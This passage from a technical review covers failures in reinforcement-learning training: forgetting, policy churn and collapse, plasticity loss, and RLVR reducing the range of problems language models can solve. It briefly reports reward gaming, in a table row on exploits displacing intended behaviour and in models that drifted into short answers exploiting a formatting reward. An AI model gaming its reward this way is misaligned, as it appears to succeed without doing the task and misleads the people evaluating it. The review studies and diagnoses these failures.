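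In *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game, by contrast, training on one segment reduced the errors in nearly every segment, and the Memento agent made no significant progress. This makes sense, because returning the ball takes the same skill at any score. So the harm depends on how much the parts of a task have in common, and an agent can train on a game for a long time without suffering it.

Rainbow's replay buffer mixes old experience with new, which should have helped prevent forgetting. But Rainbow samples steps with large errors more often, so in *Montezuma's Revenge* it trained on the stages of the game roughly in turn. It sampled almost entirely from the opening stage at first, then from all the stages, and later mainly from the last. This is close to the order in which McCloskey and Cohen presented their sums.

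### When further training destroys a pre-trained skill

Unlike the Memento agents, which learned everything from scratch, the agents that Wołczyk and colleagues studied start with useful skills from earlier training and then fine-tune on a larger task. The researchers divide this task into near states, which the agent meets from the start, and far states, which it reaches only by getting through the near ones. An agent that can already handle the far states may lose that ability while it trains on the near ones.

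An agent can lose its skill in states far from the start of a task in two ways. In a state coverage gap, the agent performs well in the far states but was never trained on the near ones, like a robot that can pick up objects but can't open the drawer they are in. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that can do the whole task. Its small errors add up, so it seldom reaches the far states, and correcting its behaviour in the near states damages its behaviour in the far ones.

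A policy with one weight is enough to produce both. In the researchers' example, an agent moves between a near state and a far state. Going to the far state pays 1 and so does staying there, while staying in the near state pays nothing and leaving the far state costs 1. The agent goes to the far state with probability θ, and once there it stays with probability

$$f(\theta) = 2\,|\theta - 0.5|$$

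At θ = 0 the agent never goes to the far state, though it would always stay if it were there. At θ = 1 it goes there and stays, which gives the highest possible value, 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. But to get from 0 to 1, training has to pass through θ = 0.5, where the agent leaves the far state at every opportunity and the value is only 0.34. Gradient training stops at θ = 0.11, where the agent stays in the far state 78% of the time and the value is 2.22. With a separate number for each state, the agent could have learned to go to the far state without unlearning how to stay there.

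For the imperfect cloning gap, the researchers changed the rewards so that staying in the near state pays 0.99, and they changed f so that it dips slightly when θ falls below 1. A perfect copy of the expert has θ = 1. If copying errors lower θ to 0.95, training pushes it to 0.08. The agent has nearly stopped going to the far state, but the value is still 9.93, so the change hardly shows in its reward.

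### Methods for holding on to a skill

Wołczyk and colleagues compared several ways to stop this. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for moving the weights θ away from their pre-trained values θ*:

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

where F measures how strongly the old policy's behaviour depends on each weight. Behavioural cloning and kickstarting penalise changes in behaviour instead:

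$$L_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\right], \qquad L_{\text{KS}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi_\theta}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\right]$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the old policy π* with the current one. The two formulas differ only in where the states come from. Behavioural cloning uses a stored collection B of states from the earlier training, while kickstarting uses the states the agent is visiting now.

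The largest test used *NetHack*, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon. The starting policy had 33 million parameters and had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded steps. The policy rarely got beyond the first dungeon level, so this was a case of the imperfect cloning gap.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no further training | 5,218 |
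| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Fine-tuned | 647 |
| Fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuned with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuned with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning left the agent worse than it would have been without pre-training. Elastic weight consolidation limited the loss, while kickstarting and behavioural cloning let the agent improve. The researchers also switched off the usual bonus for high entropy in the runs with these three methods, so the methods may not account for the whole difference. They tested the far states separately by starting agents on a deeper level, where those trained with plain fine-tuning did worse than those trained with kickstarting or behavioural cloning.

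In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent pre-trained from the seventh room onwards was then fine-tuned from the first. With plain fine-tuning, its success rate in the seventh room dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again, but never returned to its old level. Adding behavioural cloning or elastic weight consolidation kept the rate stable. Behavioural cloning gave the best overall score, but it did not prevent the drop in a variant where pre-training began at the fourteenth room.

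In the robot task, a simulated arm had to complete four stages: hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall. The arm had already mastered the last two. After 100,000 steps of plain fine-tuning, its success rate on the last stage was zero, even though the network still assigned high probability to some of the right actions. It later relearned the stage with a different policy and ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, it completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Elastic weight consolidation and keeping some old experience in the replay buffer helped less.

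When the researchers put the familiar stages first, plain fine-tuning worked as well as the protective methods. In this order, the arm practised its old skills from the start and had no chance to forget them. This is good evidence that the gap in practice, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the loss.

Kickstarting performed best in *NetHack* but failed completely on the other two tasks, for a reason we can see in the building example. Suppose somebody trains an agent only in the corridor and then starts it in the hall, where it has had no training and happens to choose left 90% of the time. Kickstarting pulls the agent back towards this meaningless preference. It also does nothing to protect the choice of corridor door, because the agent hardly ever visits the corridor. Behavioural cloning leaves the agent free to learn in the hall and keeps training it on the corridor.

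In *NetHack*, the old policy already played the first level reasonably well, so imitating it there helped the agent get deeper into the dungeon. But kickstarting was poor at preserving the agent's skill at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon. Behavioural cloning preserved it better because its stored data included Sokoban. All of these methods can do harm if the old policy plays badly, because they also hinder improvement.

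### Policy churn

An agent's preferred action can also change in many states when nobody changes the data. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied Atari agents that pick the action with the highest estimated value. A single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the agent changes its preferred action about a million times in an average state.

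Much of this change is unrelated to improvement. In *Pong*, about 5% of the agent's preferred actions still changed with every update after its performance had levelled off.

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. It stayed high when they froze the data, so the agent's changing experience isn't the main cause. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. Their best explanation is that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as the change in a network's output on inputs outside the training batch. It connects churn to the interference formula by showing that this change depends mainly on the inner products of the gradients and on the errors the update corrects.

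An agent can play well despite frequent churn in its choice of action because the choice often makes no difference, for example when the character is falling and the controls do nothing. Churn also makes the agent try different things. Many agents learned well without any random actions, but when the researchers removed both the random actions and most of the churn, performance often collapsed. Suppressing churn could therefore cause the narrowing of exploration that makes agents lose behaviour.

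The churn measurements used states from the agent's own recent experience. If a change does harm in those states, the agent will soon run into the problem and can correct it. In states it no longer visits, a harmful change would presumably last until another update happened to reverse it.

### Forgetting on a fixed set of problems

These game-playing agents are small and old by current standards, and more recent work has looked for the same process in language models. Under GRPO, a problem that the model always answers correctly drops out of the update, even though training usually draws problems at random from a fixed collection and can still select it. Meanwhile, training on other problems continues to change the weights.

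Shen and colleagues call the resulting loss endogenous forgetting, because the model's own changes alter what it learns from. To isolate the effect, they saved the answers with positive scores from several GRPO runs. They then trained fresh copies of the starting models to imitate the same set of answers, either in the order the original model had produced them or in random order.

In all six combinations of model and subject, the copy trained in the original order had a larger unrecovered loss than the copy trained in random order. Unrecovered loss is the average drop from a model's best success rate on each problem. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model on programming, the loss was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 in random order, while pass@64 was 71.2% in the original order and 77.6% in random order. The original order also led to higher peak success rates on individual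 problems in every case. On logic puzzles, the higher peaks outweighed the larger loss, and the original order finished with a pass@1 of 51.0%, against 47.9% for random order.

The disappearance of mastered problems explains at most part of the forgetting, because Shen and colleagues saw similar forgetting when they kept the problems that the model had answered perfectly in training. The model's answers to each problem also change as its policy changes, so later training can displace an earlier solution even if the problem keeps coming up.

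Sanati and colleagues found forgetting even in networks trained on randomly ordered data from a fixed source. They let each network learn from its own predictions, which contain nothing new, and counted it as forgetting if the predictions changed on average. By this measure, all the networks they tested forgot to some degree. The ones that learned fastest forgot a moderate amount, which suggests that preventing all forgetting would also slow learning. The researchers argue that balancing learning and forgetting is especially hard in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps changing the data.

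Shen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The model forgot how to solve puzzles it had solved before, and once it stopped producing correct answers to them, it could no longer learn from them. Within 150 steps it had largely stopped improving, and the share of training puzzles that still affected the weights was dropping towards zero. It ended up solving 31.8% of the test puzzles, well short of the 58.6% reached by a second run that kept training on its own past successes.

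## Policy collapse and the loss of the ability to learn

The puzzle-solving model stopped improving, but an agent can also lose reward it was already earning. Policy collapse is a large fall in the agent's own reward while it is still training on the same task. Narrowing and specification gaming can both happen without such a fall. An agent that settles on the pantry still earns 1 per attempt, and reward usually rises when an agent starts using an exploit.

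### A robot that stops walking

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints to walk forwards. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on, and kept the floor's friction constant. The average reward rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed every attempt and could no longer learn to walk efficiently.

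Experiments of this kind usually stop at about three million steps, so many researchers would have seen only the rise in reward. Reward also fell substantially with two other simulated robots in runs of up to 100 million steps.

According to Dohare and colleagues, the reward fell because the agent forgot a good policy, and it did not recover because the network had lost the ability to relearn one. Researchers have traced the start of the fall to the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, and to the network's internal representation of the agent's situation.

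### When the optimiser takes oversized steps

Dohare, Lan and Mahmood showed in 2023 that PPO can collapse in long runs and linked this to Adam, the most common optimiser in reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), Adam can make sudden, large weight changes when the data keep shifting, even if the gradient is small.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

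$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Apart from some small corrections, it then changes the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. If the gradient is constant, this ratio is 1. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand. When the gradient suddenly grows, m adjusts faster than v, so the ratio rises above 1.

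Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, calculated by how much. If the gradient has long been constant and then becomes k times larger, the ratio at the n-th update after the jump is

$$u_n = \frac{\beta_1^{\,n} + k\,(1-\beta_1^{\,n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{\,n} + k^2\,(1-\beta_2^{\,n})}}$$

For a very large jump, the first step is about 3.2 times the intended size. By this formula, the steps grow to 6.6 times the intended size at the twelfth update and are still 3.2 times too large at the hundredth. Even a tenfold jump produces steps 5.2 times too large after 17 updates. If β₁ equals β₂, the steps can't exceed the intended size, because the average of a set of numbers is never larger than the square root of their average square. This is why Dohare, Lan and Mahmood proposed making the two settings equal.

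The gradient jumps because PPO starts a new learning problem each time it collects a batch of rollouts. Ellis and colleagues found that gradients grow significantly after such changes.

Narrowing exploration can make the gradients larger still. Many robot policies draw each movement a from a normal distribution around a preferred movement μ, with standard deviation σ. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the gradient is about 1/σ. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proved that under mild conditions PPO's gradients grow at least this fast as σ shrinks, while the curvature of its objective grows like 1/σ². When σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients grow about tenfold and the largest stable learning rate falls about a hundredfold. An agent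 that has nearly stopped exploring can therefore become unstable even on a task it performs well.

Making β₁ and β₂ equal helps in some tasks but not in others, so oversized steps can't be the only reason agents get worse. When Dohare and colleagues changed the floor's friction every two million steps, PPO with both settings at 0.99 made much smaller updates and did much better than standard PPO, but it still got worse with successive changes. Ellis and colleagues found no significant benefit in the game Craftax. In *Self-Driving Car Racing*, an agent with equal settings scored 700 in under 100,000 steps, faster than the others, and then quickly collapsed.

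### When the network stops telling situations apart

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) examined the policy network itself in *No Representation, No Trust*. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games for 100 million frames and on four simulated robots for five million, with five random seeds per setting. In each network they recorded the features, the outputs of the last hidden layer, from which the final layer computes the action probabilities.

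For a batch of states, the features form a table of numbers. Its approximate rank is the smallest number of independent patterns that together account for more than 99% of the variation:

$$\text{rank} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} s_j^2} > 0.99\right\}$$

where D is the number of features and the s's are the table's singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern, in decreasing order. If four patterns account for 95%, 4.5%, 0.4% and 0.1% of the variation, the rank is 2. A network whose rank is very low can't respond differently to many different situations.

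Moalla and colleagues found that the policy's rank declined in five of the six games. They trained each of the four robots with two types of network, and the rank declined in seven of the eight combinations. Reward collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. More passes over each batch of rollouts made the collapse happen sooner, but with long enough training it happened at every number of passes they tried.

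PPO is designed to prevent sudden changes in the policy. It divides the new probability of each sampled action by the old one and stops pushing this ratio further once it leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. However, this limit applies to each state separately, and an update for one state can move the ratio outside the range in another.

Moalla and colleagues analysed this with two states and a network that has only one working feature. In an example where the feature is twice as large in the second state as in the first, the agent starts by choosing each of two actions half the time, and training favours the same action in both states. With ε = 0.2, PPO stops training on the second state once that action's probability reaches 60% there, but continues training on the first state until it reaches 60% there too. By then, the action's probability in the second state has risen to 69%, so the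 ratio of new to old probability is 1.38 instead of 1.2. If the feature were five times as large in the second state, the probability there would reach 88%. A network with many independent features suffers much less from this interference.

In the Atari runs, the ratios went far beyond the limit around the time of collapse, but the researchers found no significant relation between the ratios and the rank while the rank was still high. They think a poor representation weakens the limit, and the larger policy changes that result damage the representation further. In support of this, adding a penalty for changing the features too much between batches prevented the collapses in two Atari games.

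### Random in every state

An entropy monitor would not detect this collapse, because the collapsed policies had high entropy. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A neuron whose input is negative in every state is called dead, because it contributes nothing and receives no gradient. When every neuron in the last hidden layer is dead, the action probabilities depend only on the constants in the final layer, so they are the same in every state and the agent acts almost at random.

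A healthy agent that picks the right one of four actions 97% of the time might have an entropy of 0.17. Policy collapse could raise this to the maximum of 1.39, at which the agent picks all four actions equally often. A designer worried about entropy collapse might mistake the rise for a welcome return to exploration.

The failure becomes visible when the designer compares states. One way is to take the entropy of the average policy and subtract the average entropy of the policy in each state:

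$$I = H\!\left(\mathbb{E}_s[\pi(\cdot \mid s)]\right) - \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\right]$$

If the healthy agent needs each action in a quarter of the states, I is 1.39 − 0.17 = 1.22. For the collapsed agent, I is zero. Moalla and colleagues used a similar measure, the variance of the policy across states, which also fell to zero.

### Clipping the weights

Weights grow in many of these failures, so Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) tried simply limiting their size in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*. If a layer's weights start between −s and s, their method resets any weight outside the range [−κs, κs] to the nearest end of that range. In a layer with 64 inputs, s could be 0.125, so κ = 3 would keep every weight between −0.375 and 0.375.

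Researchers compared PPO with and without clipping on simulated robots, averaging over 30 runs. Without clipping, reward gradually fell in several tasks, and each update changed the policy more and more. With clipping, the changes stayed small and the agents kept improving. Clipping also reduced the share of saturated neurons, whose output is so close to its maximum or minimum that less than a tenth of the gradient passes through. In some tasks the policy didn't collapse even without clipping, so training with PPO for a long time doesn't always lead to collapse.

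### Why a collapsed agent may not recover

The collapsed Atari agents still tried every action, at least in the states they reached, so they had some data to relearn from. But their networks had become much worse at learning. This decline in a network's ability to learn anything new after long training is called plasticity loss.

Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the loss of the ability to learn with a long series of image tasks. In each task, they trained a network on 1,200 pictures to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, then tested it on 200 others. For the next task they used a new pair and kept all the network's weights except those of the output layer. On early tasks the network got up to 88% of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Forgetting can't explain this, because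 each test covered only what the network had just studied.

Three changes inside the networks accompanied the loss in further experiments: more dead neurons, larger weights and a lower effective rank. Effective rank is another measure of how many independent patterns the features contain:

$$\text{erank} = e^{H(p)}, \qquad p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the total strength and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18. The same kind of damage appeared in the walking robot, where most neurons became dormant and the rank of the features dropped markedly.

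Plasticity loss makes it harder for an agent to relearn what it has forgotten. An agent that forgets how to play an early part of a game usually recovers, because failing there gives it more practice at that part. A network that has lost plasticity learns from that practice slowly or not at all. Ebbinghaus's measure of saving, the fraction of the original training time saved when relearning, can even be negative. If a skill first took a million steps to learn and now takes four million, the saving is −3.

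An agent may therefore fail to relearn because it never tries the behaviour, like the card-playing agent, or because its network can't learn from trying it. Moalla and colleagues used a test that separates these causes. They saved copies of the policy network during training and gave each copy a fixed number of updates to imitate a randomly initialised network. The error remaining after these updates rose steeply for copies saved around the time of collapse. Poor exploration can't explain this, because the test supplied all the data.

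Dormant neurons alone are a poor sign that an agent has lost the ability to learn. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained agents with Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy method in which a second network, the critic, estimates the value of actions. In one task, agents kept improving even though more than three quarters of the neurons in the critic's last hidden layer were dormant. In two other tasks, some runs failed because the critic's estimates grew out of control. How much these estimates grew in the first 15,000 steps predicted which runs would fail, but the share of dormant neurons predicted failure no better than chance. Dormancy may still reduce performance, because resetting the critic periodically led to higher reward in all six pairs of runs they compared.

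Larger networks seem to lose plasticity later. According to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), language models with more than 100 million parameters eventually lose some of their ability to adapt to new text, even when the mix of languages in their training data never changed. Increasing model size delayed the loss, often by a large amount of text.

Plasticity loss may also limit what reinforcement learning can add to a language model. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often improved little under reinforcement learning after training too long on example answers. The paper attributes this to lost plasticity, but these models were also overconfident in their choice of tokens. An overconfident model samples few alternatives, so narrowed exploration could limit improvement even in a network that can still learn.

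### Unstable updates in language models

Language models can also collapse during reinforcement learning, often because of a few extreme updates. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems that include images, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Training collapsed partway through with GRPO and with two similar algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++.

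They blame a gap in the limit that these algorithms take from PPO. For a token with ratio r and advantage A, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\left(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where clip moves r to the nearest end of the allowed range. Suppose r has reached 10 and ε is 0.2. If A is +1, the smaller term is 1.2, which doesn't depend on r, so the token produces no gradient. If A is −1, the smaller term is −10, and the token counts ten times as much as it would at r = 1. The update pushes in the right direction, since it makes a token from a bad answer less likely, but a few such tokens can dominate the whole batch.

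Capping the ratio at 3 for negative advantages kept GRPO stable, as did penalising any large change from the previous policy. Removing the ratio from the formula also prevented policy collapse, but versions that did this without limiting each update drifted into trivially short answers that exploited the reward for correct formatting.

The ratio can also be wrong before the model has learned anything from a batch. Most large systems generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In the training of *LongCat-Next* (2026), the difference was usually about 0.001. But some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the first program and only about 0.01 in the second, and a single such token could be enough to trigger a collapse. As the two programs' probabilities diverged, gradients and entropy rose sharply,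 and reward eventually fell. An entropy monitor that only checks for low values would also miss this failure.

Using the 16-bit number format FP16 in both programs improves their numerical agreement and can reduce collapses, although *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) warns that the format's smaller range makes numerical overflow more likely. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes as training proceeds and that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it at a safe level. This suggests that the size of the updates matters as well as rounding errors.

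Correcting the mismatch exactly can itself cause instability, because it multiplies some updates by very large ratios. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the exact correction produced a peak gradient size of 70. Three methods that bounded the ratio for each token kept the peak below 4 and reached higher training rewards, between 0.859 and 0.867. With no correction, reward stayed near 0.74.

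Some collapses don't recur when researchers repeat the run. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Gemma 4 model whose accuracy fell to zero while its gradient spiked. The model probably wasn't exploiting the reward, because its reward for correct formatting also fell to zero, and that is usually the easiest reward to keep. A second run with the same random seeds didn't collapse.

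A developer who saved a copy of the agent from before such a spike can restart training from it with smaller updates. If the copy then learns normally, the large updates caused the collapse rather than an earlier loss of plasticity.

### How to tell the five processes apart

Several of these processes can occur in one run. The walking robot, for example, lost its reward, forgot a good policy and became unable to relearn it. The table lists what a designer can measure to tell these processes apart.

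| Process | What falls | What can stay high | Cause | Identifying test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The range of actions tried and states visited | Reward | Updates favour actions that are already common, and rare ones drop out of the sample | Start a copy in a neglected state, let it train there, and see whether it earns more |
| Displacement by an exploit | The share of attempts that do the job as intended | Reward, which often rises | The exploit earns more than the intended behaviour | Close the loophole, or score attempts with a separate measure of the real goal |
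| Catastrophic forgetting | Skill in situations missing from recent data | Reward in the situations the agent still meets | Training on other situations changes shared weights | Put the agent back in the old situation and compare it with a saved earlier copy |
| Policy collapse | The agent's own reward on an unchanged task | Policy entropy | Oversized updates, or features too poor for PPO's limit to work | Compare reward with its earlier peak, then check update sizes and whether actions still differ between states |
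| Plasticity loss | The speed and quality of new learning | Performance on what the network has already learned | Long training leaves dead neurons, large weights or low-rank features | Give a copy and a fresh network the same new data and the same number of updates |

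## Language models that answer better but solve fewer problems

A language model trained with RLVR can lose the ability to solve many problems while its usual score, the share it gets right on the first attempt, keeps rising. Unlike policy collapse, which shows up as a fall in reward, this loss becomes visible only when the model tries each problem many times.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after RLVR, across several model families, sizes, training algorithms and benchmarks. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem in one attempt (pass@1), but the base models solved more problems when both were given enough attempts (pass@k with a large k). Yue and colleagues also concluded that the base models could already produce every line of reasoning the trained models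 used.

Zhou (2026) calls this reversal "pass@k inversion" in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on olympiad-level mathematics three times, with different random seeds, and tested it on problems outside the training set.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| After GRPO | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |

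Training more than doubled pass@1, but the advantage had disappeared by 256 attempts. The final gap of 0.8 points is about the size of the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.7), so this table is stronger evidence that training didn't increase coverage than that it reduced it. Coverage falls much more on other benchmarks.

### Why the curves cross

Pass@1 averages the success rates, whereas pass@256 comes close to counting the problems whose success rate isn't tiny.

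The derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate p makes this precise:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate p is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 0.5% increases pass@256 from 23% to 72%. Raising it from 12.5% to 100% adds almost nothing, because a model with a 12.5% success rate has only a 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ probability of failing all 256 attempts.

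RLVR systems often sample eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the model is almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can therefore raise pass@1 but can hardly raise pass@256. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such updates overtraining with respect to coverage, and they find in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most updates in standard RLVR are of this kind.

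One success in eight attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is near 1/8. A problem with a true rate of 0.1% produces a success in about one in 125 groups of eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 23%. If we assume that all success rates are equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 after one success in eight is still 99.9%. But the same assumption gives 96.6% after no successes in eight, which is surely too optimistic for a collection with many very hard problems.

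A group of eight wrong answers is weak evidence that a problem is outside the model's coverage. Even when the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it fails eight times in a row 87% of the time.

### Problems that enter and leave coverage

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, its success rate on those problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but its pass@1 on a validation set stayed at around 72%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems it answered correctly at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64%.

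They also tested the model on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. The base model's average pass@1 was about 26% and its average pass@256 was about 80%. After 5 epochs of training, these averages were 37.3% and 75.2%, and after 20 epochs they were 37.7% and 70.6%. The first five epochs therefore produced nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and about half of the loss in pass@256.

A model can solve fewer problems overall after training and still solve some that it couldn't before. To look for such gains, the researchers tracked 976 test problems individually, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 256 answers was correct. The base model solved 711 and failed 265.

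| After 20 epochs | Entered coverage (of 265) | Left coverage (of 711) |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 38 | 152 |
| With at least 2 correct answers on the solved side | 17 | 91 |
| With at least 5 | 3 | 32 |

The lower rows matter because problems can enter or leave coverage by chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If its success rate is the same in two separate tests, the problem will seem to enter coverage 24% of the time and leave it 24% of the time.

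Yuan and colleagues calculated how likely such accidents are. If the success rate hasn't changed and the two tests together contain c correct answers, the probability that all of them fall in one particular test is

$$\binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c}$$

This is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. Most of the 38 entries could easily be luck, but 32 of the losses were on problems that the base model had solved at least five times.

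More problems entered coverage early in training. After two epochs, 70 of the 265 had done so, though again only three had five or more correct answers. Across six checkpoints, 134 entered at least once, and 68 of those were in coverage at two checkpoints in a row. Repeated entries are harder to attribute to a single lucky sample, although problems with a constant success rate of 0.2% would also produce many of them. The evidence that RLVR removes problems from coverage is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it adds them.

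The counts also don't quite match the paper's main results. They imply that the base model solved 71% of OlympiadBench within 256 attempts, but the results table gives 78.5%. A different scoring rule may explain the gap.

### Training only on unsolved problems

Yuan and colleagues tested which updates did the damage by training separate versions of the model, each updated on only one group of problems, those with zero, one, four or eight correct answers out of eight. Training only on the problems with zero correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. With the other groups, pass@256 fell further the more correct answers the group had.

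Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, because all the scores are zero. Yuan and colleagues used a method that gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the others, so the update makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and everything else more likely. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 0.1% of the time. If training cuts the wrong answer to 30% and the other answers share the freed probability in proportion to their current probabilities, the right one rises to 0.175%. The model's pass@256 goes from 23% to 36%, even though it never sampled the right answer during training.

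This explanation fits GRPO less well. GRPO already skips problems when all eight answers are correct, so updates on those problems can't have directly caused its pass@256 on the easier benchmark MATH-500 to fall from 96.2% to 93.0%.

The researchers then turned the idea into a training method, Bayesian boundary gating. For a problem with m correct answers out of n, it estimates how much pass@k would gain from a higher success rate:

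$$u(m) = k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{n-m+j}{n+1+j}$$

This weight is the average of the derivative above over the success rates that are plausible given the sample. In the experiments, k is 16 and n is 8, so the weight is 6.0 for a problem with no correct answers, 2.1 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. The method drops problems with four or more correct answers from the update. It builds on an earlier method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones.

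| | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Earlier method, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Earlier method, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| With gating, 20 epochs | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Gating kept the base model's coverage and most of the gain in pass@1. But stopping after five epochs came within two points of gating in every comparison, with a quarter of the training. Each row comes from a single run, so differences this small may not hold if the runs were repeated. The model also has to attempt a problem before the program can drop it, which limits how much computation gating saves.

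### Losses on problems the base model rarely solved

To look for the losses, Zhou sorted problems by how often the base model solved them. The important group, which Zhou calls boundary problems, are those the base model solves in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts. It usually fails such a problem on the first attempt but has a reasonable chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

In a study of 3,000 held-out problems, training with GRPO lowered pass@256 on the boundary problems by 39 percentage points. On average, the trained model could no longer solve 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved.

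These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Another table lists 201 losses across all problems, too few to include the 654 boundary problems. If pass@256 fell by 39 points on a sizeable group, some other group must have gained a lot for the overall figure to fall by only 0.8. But problems that the base model solved more often were already close to 100% and had little room to improve, and Zhou reports little change on those it almost never solved. The tables may describe different sets of problems, but I would not rely on the size of the effect.

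Yuan and colleagues' counts support its direction. In their experiment, 152 problems left coverage, and the base model had solved 120 of them fewer than five times in 256 attempts. Some of those 120 will have dropped out by chance, which is most likely for rarely solved problems.

Zhou explains the losses with a model of two modes, or families of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The base model chooses the correct mode with probability w. If training could use the exact expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the new probability would be

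$$w' = \frac{w\,e^{\beta}}{w\,e^{\beta} + 1 - w}$$

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. This is always an increase. With β = 5, for example, a correct mode that starts at 1% ends at 60%. So the reward itself doesn't favour the loss of rare correct answers.

Models can lose the ability to solve some problems because they rarely sample correct answers to them during training. When a model's success rate on a problem is 1%, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Over 20 epochs, the model writes 160 answers to each problem. If its success rate stayed at 1%, it would have a 20% chance of never writing a correct answer. At 0.2%, the chance would be 73%. Updates on other problems also change the shared weights and make the model more certain of its usual answers, so correct answers can become even rarer before training has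 reinforced them.

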